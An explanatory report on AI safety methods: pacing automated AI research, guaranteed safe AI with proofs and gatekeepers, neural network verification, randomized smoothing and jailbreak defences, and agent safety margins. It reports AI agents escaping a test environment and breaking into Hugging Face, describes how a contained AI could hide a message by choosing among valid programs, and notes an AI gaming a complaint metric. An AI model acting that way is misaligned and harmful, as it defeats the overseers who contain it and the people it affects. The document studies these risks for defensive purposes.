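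According to the iXBT article, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the firm Gladstone AI, for a report published in October, that full recursive self-improvement would begin in three to twelve months, or even sooner, unless government intervention slowed it. Chan and colleagues, extrapolating METR's measurements, tentatively suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that last several months. If either forecast is right, r will start to matter soon, but neither helps to estimate its value.

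### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that prompted Alex Zhao's comparison with the Trinity test. Its 1,386 signatories warn that automating AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that AI's ability to create better AI "reaches a critical point, just like a runaway nuclear chain reaction."

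The statement does not say where that point is. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that it doesn't call for a pause either. The signatories disagree about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

Others have proposed thresholds. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that governments specify when automated research becomes likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Chan and colleagues suggest considering limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Forethought proposes that companies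 commit not to exceed about five times the recent pace of software progress without strong security, safeguards against misaligned AI and outside approval of major decisions.

A limit on pace is easier to check than a limit on r, because a company can measure how quickly its software is improving without knowing why. But it could leave very little time to respond. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, and full automation from the start, progress would reach five times today's pace after about 15 months and ten times today's pace less than two months after that. A company that waited for the fivefold mark before preparing its safeguards would probably be too late, so Forethought wants monitoring to trigger a response some way below it.

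### Why a value below 1 is not a safety certificate

A chain reaction dies out when k is below 1, but software keeps improving when r is below 1, although each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought gives an example with r = 0.7, in which full automation has already cut the first doubling to a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software therefore improves about 30-fold in less than a year, starting from systems that can already do all AI research. Forethought calls this a "fizzle", but a regulator might still be concerned about improvement this fast.

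The value of r can also change. AI research alters the system whose r economists are trying to estimate, whereas a vessel of uranium solution keeps the same k until somebody alters the vessel or its surroundings. Eventually r must fall, because there is a limit to what fixed hardware can do, but a new type of AI could raise it first. Chan and colleagues note that economists have validated these equations on growth of a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

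Measuring one company at a time could also understate the risk. Burtsev shows that several companies can each be below the threshold while the industry as a whole is above it, because they learn from one another. Suppose two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own research and gain another 0.4 from the other's. The combined number is 1.1. Operators of plutonium plants face the same problem when neutrons pass between neighbouring vessels, but they can move the vessels apart.

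Above all, r measures how progress accelerates, not what the systems do. If the systems were safe, a value above 1 could bring medical cures years earlier. Unsafe systems can cause harm even when r is well below 1. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, at a time when Cunningham and colleagues' estimate put the loop below its threshold.

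## Guaranteed safe AI: proving a bound on harm

The value of r describes how AI research accelerates, but judging whether a system is safe requires examining what it does. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals under which developers would prove mathematically, before a system acts, that the harm it can cause stays below a stated limit.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general framework. Its 17 contributors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Max Tegmark, who proposed the Compton constant. They wanted something stronger than testing, which can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none is left. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

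### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines precisely which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to work out the system's effects, checks them against the specification, and issues a certificate that other people can check.

The certificate might be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does. The definition also allows an estimate that would approach the right bound with enough computing time. A system could therefore be called "guaranteed safe" on the basis of an estimate that hasn't yet reached the right bound.

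Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that a program never prints a password. It cannot check for most harms, which happen later and outside the computer. Checking a proof does not require understanding the AI or trusting its motives, because the proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The table gives the two ends of each scale, with a simple controller for an electricity grid in between.

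| Component | Bottom of the scale | A simple grid controller | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Assumptions hidden in the training data | Equations that engineers wrote and checked | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | None | A limited rule, written by hand | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No numerical guarantee | A proof that covers every disturbance the model allows | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

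### A controller for a power grid

Britain's grid runs at about 50 hertz (Hz), and the frequency drifts when supply and demand do not match. An Oxford team is working on AI that would help balance the grid by coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Grid operators have not adopted this kind of AI because it lacks safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The team planned to write rigorous specifications and build a software platform for testing controllers against them. A much simpler controller, with invented numbers, shows how the three components fit together.

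Let x be the grid's deviation from 50 Hz. Every second, the controller uses batteries to remove a fraction c of the deviation, and then homes and power stations add a disturbance, w. The world model is

next x = (1 − c) × x + w.

The model assumes only that w lies between −0.1 and +0.1 Hz, and doesn't predict when people will boil their kettles. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way, with a model that lists a range of possible behaviours without their probabilities and a proof that has to cover all of them.

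The specification is that x must stay between −0.5 and +0.5 Hz. To prove this, the verifier has to show that the controller always removes at least a fifth of the deviation and never more than all of it. Even from the edge of the permitted range, the next deviation is then at most

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5 Hz.

A grid that starts within the limits is therefore still within them a second later, and the same argument applies to every later second. Testing cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many possible sequences of disturbances.

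If the controller is a neural network, the hard step is proving that it removes a fifth of the deviation from every starting point, which requires special methods for verifying individual networks. Nora Ammann, who now directs the British government's research programme on the subject, hopes to use what she calls neural certificates (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). Such a certificate is a mathematical function whose existence implies that the system is stable. The classic example is a quantity that can only fall as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Finding such a function for a complicated system can be extremely hard, so an AI searches for it and a small trusted program checks the result.

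Sometimes a large power station will fail and the disturbance will exceed 0.1 Hz. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, the specification holds for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million per second, even a flawless proof would leave up to about an 8% chance of leaving the limits during a day (86,400 seconds). Reducing that chance to one in a thousand would require an ε of about one in 86 million per second.

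For this reason the framework adds a monitor to detect signs that the world model is wrong, and a simpler backup controller that can take over. The backup is needed because a live grid, like a moving car, can't be left without a controller. It also makes the proof easier, because the verifier only has to show that for the next second or two the AI controller will keep the grid in a state the backup can recover from, rather than that the AI controller is safe forever.

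The verified controller could still do harm. It might keep the frequency steady by switching off heat pumps on a freezing night, because the specification does not require it to keep homes warm. Engineers could add a rule about heating, but only if they anticipated the problem.

### Bounds without a complete model

For many tasks, nobody can write a world model this simple or list every kind of harm. Two theoretical results give a bound under weaker assumptions.

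The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the first, called a quantilizer, in 2016. Suppose grid engineers have a long record of safe decisions, and a computer can score possible actions by how much money each would save. A system that always took the highest-scoring action might choose something bizarre, with dangers the score doesn't measure. A quantilizer uses the score to rank only the actions the engineers might take, then picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by how often the engineers would choose it.

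With q = 0.01, the quantilizer acts like an engineer on the best day out of a hundred, as judged by the score. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the engineers, so

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × the engineers' expected harm.

If the engineers cause a blackout once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 decisions. This hundredfold rise is the worst case, in which every harmful action happens to score well. A smaller q increases the savings but weakens the bound.

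This result doesn't require a definition of harm. It holds for every kind of harm that the engineers rarely cause, including kinds nobody has thought of. It assumes that an action has the same effect whoever takes it, and that good outcomes do not cancel out bad ones.

The bound gets much weaker over a series of decisions. If a disaster requires a particular run of ten decisions, and the system quantilizes each one separately, the run can become 100¹⁰ times as likely, which makes the bound useless. Quantilizing whole ten-step plans brings the factor back to 100, but requires a reliable record of the engineers' plans. A quantilizer also never does anything that the engineers would never do, which rules out much of what people want from a superhuman system.

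In 2024 Bengio and several colleagues published a bound that needs no trusted record. Their system considers many hypotheses about how the world works and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the data. For any proposed action, each hypothesis implies some probability of harm. The weighted average of these can be too optimistic, because the true hypothesis may be one of the more pessimistic ones. But the average includes the true hypothesis's own contribution, so

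harm under the true hypothesis ≤ average harm ÷ weight of the true hypothesis.

If the weighted average risk across the hypotheses is one in 10,000 and the true hypothesis has a weight of 20%, the real risk is at most one in 2,000.

Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so its weight is also unknown. Bengio and his colleagues therefore search for a plausible hypothesis under which the action is likely to cause harm, and reject the action if that likelihood is too high. This works because the true hypothesis rarely loses much of its weight as data come in. The chance that its weight ever falls below 1% of its starting value is at most 1%.

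The simple version of the bound is very cautious in practice. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of one in 1,000, an observer can be 99% confident that its weight is still at least one in 100,000. Certifying a risk of one in 1,000 would require an average risk of one in 100 million, and many useful actions would fail that test.

The bound also requires the true hypothesis to be on the list, and somebody has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the weights exactly is usually infeasible. A neural network can approximate them, and its error should shrink with more training, but the error may be large at any given moment, and the bound does not account for it.

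### "The only path to controllable AGI"

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, another contributor to the 2024 framework, made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They reason that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

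Proofs are much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker only 300 lines long. People could let an untrusted AI write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and they would need to trust only the checker. AI could help with the specification, but people would stay in charge of it.

Tegmark and Omohundro would require proofs of safety for machines as well as software. Computer chips would run only programs that had a valid proof of safety, and DNA synthesizers and drones would need proofs before acting. A terrorist group using AI to design and spread a virus would then face a check at every stage. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the most powerful deployed systems would mostly not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code.

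"Provably impossible" here means impossible according to the model used in the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want verified hardware partly for this reason, but a proof about hardware also relies on a model of the hardware.

They argue that only proof will do, because a hostile AGI would probably find any weakness that a proof hadn't ruled out. This is a good reason to distrust testing alone. Criticality analysts rely instead on computer codes with a measured bias and a margin, but they don't face an adversary. The argument still doesn't show that anyone could prove something as broad as "this AGI is safe". The 2024 paper that both men signed is more cautious. It says that other methods might also provide guarantees, and it recommends a mix of research that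 includes ordinary testing.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Advanced AI would help experts build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits and only with a proof. The programme would fund modelling and proof tools, machine learning to train systems that a verifier could check, and applications. Dalrymple wanted at least one demonstration of verified AI outperforming existing operations, perhaps in grid balancing, in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

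He also wanted rival powers to agree to use the most advanced AI only inside such safeguards. He thought they would have good reason to agree if verified AI could be ready within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

ARIA dropped large parts of this plan. In November 2025, it cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants.

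The agency then cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems such as grids and supply chains, but let first-round teams finish their work. Those projects were meant to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of as a general chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that the riskiest AI might not become openly available.

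Ammann took over as director, and in her revised plan of May 2026 she concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, which other specialists will try to break. By November 2026 ARIA had not announced the successful teams from its first call (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*).

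The most concrete result ARIA describes comes from a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chain processes and identified promising uses for verified AI. This groundwork is useful but far from a working controller with a proven bound on harm. Much of the programme's other work is basic mathematics. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) reports that 60 people, many of them pure mathematicians, met in Edinburgh to work on ways of specifying systems precisely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and may produce more by then.

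In January 2026 Dalrymple cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress (Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*). He still supports the programme. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he explained that it was always meant to keep unsafe AI in a containment vessel, "kind of like uranium", rather than to prove an AI safe. The AI writes software along with a proof, and the software is released only if the proof passes a check.

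The comparison is helpful, but engineers know what can get through the wall of a uranium vessel, whereas even a correct program that comes out of the AI's container can carry a hidden message in details that the specification leaves open. If 1,024 programs satisfy the specification, the AI can convey ten bits of information by choosing among them. One remedy is to tighten the specification until only one program satisfies it, so that the AI can only provide that program or withhold it.

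### Models of people and definitions of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues give examples ranging from translating computer code to stabilizing the climate. For code, the world model consists mostly of the inputs a program may receive and what an attacker can do. For an AI doctor, it would have to describe the human body, and for the climate, it would have to predict how the planet responds to deliberate intervention. Critics doubt that anyone can build models of people or the physical world good enough to support a guarantee.

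Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weaker guarantee. This is true, but the guarantee can become too weak to be useful. If the grid's disturbances could reach 0.2 Hz, the controller would have to remove at least 40% of each deviation. If they could exceed 0.5 Hz, no controller could pass. Human behaviour varies far more than grid frequency. A proof that a chatbot will never manipulate anyone would need a model that allows for every way a person might react, and perhaps only a chatbot that never replied would pass.

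They also argue that an AI could carry out complicated dangerous plans only if the world were predictable enough to model, in which case people could build adequate models too. But a guarantee has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one. The AI might also have a better model than its overseers.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption. For a power grid, engineers can compare the model with measurements every second, which comes close to the experimental validation that criticality codes get. There is no similar way to validate a model of how society would respond to a powerful new AI.

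Specifications raise a similar problem because harm is hard to define and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but a capable AI might learn to reduce complaints without reducing harm. They could instead try to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even unlimited data may fit several sets of preferences.

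Proponents of guaranteed safe AI point out that most other safety methods also need a formal specification of what the AI should do. AI could help write this specification by finding situations where two drafts conflict, and the public could inspect the result. This would catch many omissions, but only those that people recognize when they see them.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with rules that are easy to write, such as requiring valid credentials to log in to a computer. Dalrymple and colleagues add the example of DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such rules would be valuable even if the more ambitious plans failed. But a rule against a list of known pathogens does not stop someone from making a new one, and a rule against anything dangerous would require a reliable way to predict disease from a DNA sequence. Even a perfect model of physics would not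 be enough, because a molecule's toxicity depends on details of human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

Finally, a proof holds only within its model, so the remaining risk, as with the report on atmospheric ignition, is that the model is wrong. Some verified software has held up well in the real world. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attack by professional hackers, even aboard a helicopter with a crew. But engineers understood that environment well. The urgency comes mainly from general-purpose AI, which works in places that nobody has modelled, and success with helicopters is weak evidence that the method will work there.

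### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the most obvious objection was the amount of work required. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* conceded in 2024 that strong guarantees took a lot of work by specialists, even for simple properties of software, and predicted that AI could do much of it. AI has since done much of that work for at least one important program.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had verified core parts of the messaging app Signal's encryption code in four weeks. For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives twenty years for seL4, the small core of an operating system, and six for a verified compiler. The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to cover the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million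 to show that the compiled program that runs on a phone behaves as specified.

Researchers worked with AI models to write the specifications, which turn Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one, according to a Punjabi-language article by ETV Bharat (2026). The agents also flagged about 1% of the code for people to check. If that means 1% of the 5.3 million lines, people had about 53,000 lines to check.

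The team tested its method by putting two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and the system proved that both altered versions were insecure. This was a sensible check, because a badly written specification might have let the bugs through. Two bugs are a small sample, but the test resembles the way criticality analysts run their codes on experiments with known results.

The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* explains that the Signal proof covers only part of the protocol, so Signal is not yet one of the fully verified programs that Tom's Hardware describes as practically bulletproof. The proof also does not protect a user if an attacker gets hold of their unlocked phone. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could work for all software.

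Signal is also an unusually good case, because cryptographers have spent decades working out what a secure messaging protocol should do. Proofs that are easy to produce do not provide a similar understanding of harm. They may even make a bad specification more dangerous, since people could come to trust millions of lines of correct proof about the wrong property. Ammann, a strong supporter of the approach, warns in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, her appeal to security researchers, that a proof is only as good as its specification and assumptions, and that both are still hard to get right for real systems.

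In 2026 more than 100 contributors from 13 countries updated the Singapore report on AI safety research. They concluded that methods for proving numerical bounds are neither common nor practical for frontier models, and cannot yet give strong assurances about how such a model will behave. The steering committee included Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who are sympathetic to this approach. The report still recommends the research because it could eventually provide the kind of assurance that regulators expect for jet engines and nuclear reactors. The possible targets it lists include code written by AI and the measures used to contain an AI system, both of which need much shorter specifications than the AI's own behaviour.

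## Certified margins around a single input or action

Proving that a whole AI system is safe requires a model of the world around it, so many researchers settle for a narrower claim. They take one input to a neural network, or one moment in an AI agent's run, and calculate how much could change without changing the outcome. Theorems or measured error rates support these calculations, but each result applies only to that input or moment.

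### Checking every input in a region

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small neural networks. Each network took five numbers, including the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and produced a score for each of five possible pieces of advice. The prototype chose the advice with the lowest score.

Researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. One is that the network must never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one. This property covers infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could check such properties on networks ten times larger than earlier tools could handle.

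Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons. A neuron is on when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and it outputs that sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. If the on-off state of every neuron were known, the rest would be linear equations, and a standard method could find any input that violated the property. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how these choices make the search grow exponentially. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), Reluplex solves the linear part first and handles the on-off choices only when necessary, so it can often ignore many of them.

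The best tools today analyze a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The first outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and the second outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the tool must check that the sum never exceeds 1.5. If the tool bounds each neuron separately, it calculates that each output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum might be as high as 2, and it can't confirm the property. It then splits the input range at zero. In each half, one neuron outputs zero, so the sum is at most 1 and the property holds for every input.

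The bound of 2 was too high because it didn't account for the two neurons never being on together. An overestimate like this can stop a tool from proving a true property, but any property the tool does prove is still true. Splitting can take a long time because a large network may need a huge number of splits. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Tools for large networks therefore usually fail to prove some true properties.

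When researchers first checked ACAS Xu, a single check could take days, and some never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 standard checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The property held in 139 checks, and in the other 47 the tools found an input for which the network violated it.

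### How large the network can be

Thirteen tools entered the July 2026 competition, and the winner settled 94% of the 3,373 checks in the main track. The runner-up, which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote over two months, settled 92%.

| Network | Parameters | Checks settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
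| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, is evidently a poor guide to how hard the network is to check. Some of the VGG-16 checks changed only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, involve more complicated operations. The winning tool's developers proposed the transformer checks, and they had removed the easiest ones and any for which they could find a counterexample. One lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks. That may be a real advance, but a set without known counterexamples could hardly expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

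Verifiers are software and have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their numbers. Tools that check the actual code, including rounding, can handle networks of only up to 64 to 512 neurons, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

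Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it makes more mistakes. In one competition set, a classifier trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 labelled 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and a verifier could certify 66.0%. For a classifier trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Other researchers have tried to certify networks of more practical size. *Veriphi* (2026) applied its verifier to a 106-million-parameter model that plans cargo for Airbus transport aircraft. The verifier certified 4 of 10 sampled problems against changes of 5% in quantities such as delays and demand.

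*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checked whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and far smaller than today's frontier models, would keep the same next token (a word or part of a word) under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. At one setting, multiplying the error estimate by 1.5 certified 54% of the samples, and multiplying it by 2 certified 40%. The multiplier of 2 left no false certificates in 450 comparisons with random sampling and deliberate attacks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. Choosing a multiplier this way is closer to setting a margin in criticality analysis than to proving a theorem.

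### Adding noise and taking a vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the problem of size by using only the network's outputs. They make many copies of an image, shift every pixel value in each copy by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and take the network's most common answer. "Certified" here means that a theorem supports the margin, whether or not an outsider has checked anything.

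Picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the original image, and suppose that the network gives the winning answer on a share p of them. An attacker who alters the image moves the whole cloud by some distance d. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to that movement, with every losing answer on the far side. To have a share p of the cloud on the near side, the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the image. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. The winning answer keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, so

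certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16. In the worst case, moving the image by 0.5 would cut the winning share to 91%, moving it by 1 would cut it to 63%, and moving it by 1.16 would cut it to 50%.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over all 150,528 values in a typical test image would move each value by less than one level.

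Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling and use a cautious lower bound. The simplest such bound uses the same formula that criticality analysts use when their data do not follow a bell curve. If 299 noisy copies all get the same answer, there is 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. Doubling the radius with the same noise would require a p of about 0.999998, which would take about 1.8 million copies that all agree. More noise also increases the radius but makes the image harder to recognize. The table shows the results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

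| Radius | Noise (σ) | Correct with no attack | Correct and certified to this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

### Why a certified answer can be wrong

The formula for the radius uses the noise level and the winning share, but not the correct answer. A classifier that labelled every photograph "cat" would have a winning share of 1 and an infinite certified radius. Cohen and colleagues could leave wrong answers out of their last column because people had already labelled the test images. Someone using the classifier on a new photograph has no label, so they can't tell from a radius of 1.16 whether the answer is right.

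The radius also doesn't mark the point where harm begins, as k = 1 does for a chain reaction. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any change beyond the radius, some classifier with the same winning share would switch its answer. The real network may switch there or only much further out, and the calculation can't show which. A sticker on a road sign or a small turn of the camera can easily change the pixels by more than 1.16, so the certificate doesn't cover either one. It also doesn't measure how often such inputs will occur, which is a question about failure rates over many runs.

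The ACAS Xu property is better in that it specifies which advice would be wrong, but it still concerns only the network's output. Whether two aircraft avoid a collision also depends on the sensors, the other aircraft and how the drone responds to the advice.

### Certificates for language models

Images suit this method because a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word can't be changed slightly in the same way. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the usual noise is therefore not well defined for text. Checking every possible text is also infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

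One way around this is to verify a small filter instead of the language model. In the competition's sentence-filter set, tiny networks recognize sentences such as requests for medical advice or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, converted them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The tools then checked whether the filter gave the same result everywhere in the box, and it did in only 418 of 1,080 cases. Some of the failures may not matter, because many points in a box don't correspond to any real sentence. Even when a filter passes, a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box and so remain unchecked.

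SmoothLLM applies voting to the language model itself to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developers have forbidden. It changes random characters in N copies of a prompt, runs the model on each, and follows the majority. If each altered copy has a probability α of defeating the jailbreak, a formula in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that at least half of them do. With ten copies and an α of 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With an α of 0.3, it works only 15% of the time, compared with 30% for a single altered copy.

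The original certificate calculates α by assuming that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The paper's replacement certificate assumes only that the attack fails with at least a stated probability, which it estimates from known attacks. This assumption is more realistic, but the guarantee then depends on new attacks behaving like those already measured, and attackers have an incentive to look for ones that don't.

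*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports certified robustness to some jailbreak-style attacks on models that handle both images and text. The computation required is a serious obstacle, since smoothing normally takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of every input, and these models are slow to answer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most defences in use, including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantee, but predicts that researchers will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

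### How many random actions an agent can afford

An agent that makes a long series of decisions needs a different kind of margin. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, propose one for agents that learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. They use "criticality" to mean how much is at stake at a given moment:

criticality = expected reward if the agent follows its policy − expected reward if it first acts at random for n steps.

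Criticality here is the amount of reward an agent would lose by taking random steps, and it changes from moment to moment. In the video game Pong, it is low when the ball is far away and high when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Nuclear criticality is a state with a threshold fixed by physics, whereas here the user sets the threshold by choosing how much loss to tolerate. The safety margin is the largest number of random steps that will keep the loss within that tolerance, with about 95% confidence.

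Measuring criticality directly means simulating many random futures, which is too slow while an agent is running. Grushin and colleagues instead use a quick substitute, the gap between the agent's own ratings of its best and worst available actions. They ran 1,000 games, compared the substitute with the simulated value at one moment in each, and built a lookup table for the margin. Their longer paper, *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), tests the statistics behind the table on 200 moments held back from the fitting. Losses exceeded the predicted limit at most 7% of the time, against a target of 5%. This validates the method, but only within the games the agents were trained on.

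The main test was Beamrider, a game in which the agent's ship can be destroyed. With a tolerance of one unit of reward, one agent's margin averaged 9.2 random steps over whole games but only 2.5 just before it lost its ship. A second agent's fell from 4.7 to 2.0. The quick substitute was in its highest 5% of values just before 47% of the first agent's losses. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent about half of an agent's errors. That estimate is optimistic, because only 22% of the second agent's losses came just after such high values, and nobody tested whether a person who stepped in one move before the loss could have saved the ship.

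The definition can also make criticality low just when someone should intervene, as Grushin and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent's own policy is leading it to disaster, acting at random does little further harm or may even help. The quick substitute usually stays high in such moments because the agent has learned that similar situations matter. The substitute worked in Beamrider, where the reward measures what people want from the agent. An agent with the wrong goal would rate its actions by that goal, and its margin could look large while it harmed people. A margin of nine random steps also does not mean that people could tolerate nine steps chosen to do damage, which is the danger in a loss of control.

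## Testing a system to a bounded failure rate

A certified radius covers one input and an agent's safety margin covers one moment, but regulators and operators usually want to know how often a system will fail over all the inputs it receives in use. The obvious method is to run the system many times and count the failures. Even if it never fails, a simple formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

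### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

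p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a system that completes n trials without a failure probably has a failure rate below 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. The criticality analysts' figure of 59 experiments comes from the exact version of this rule. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so testers then need nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim.

The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, that one trial doesn't influence another, that the system stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure. If a monitor catches only 80% of failures, the limit rises to 3.75/n.

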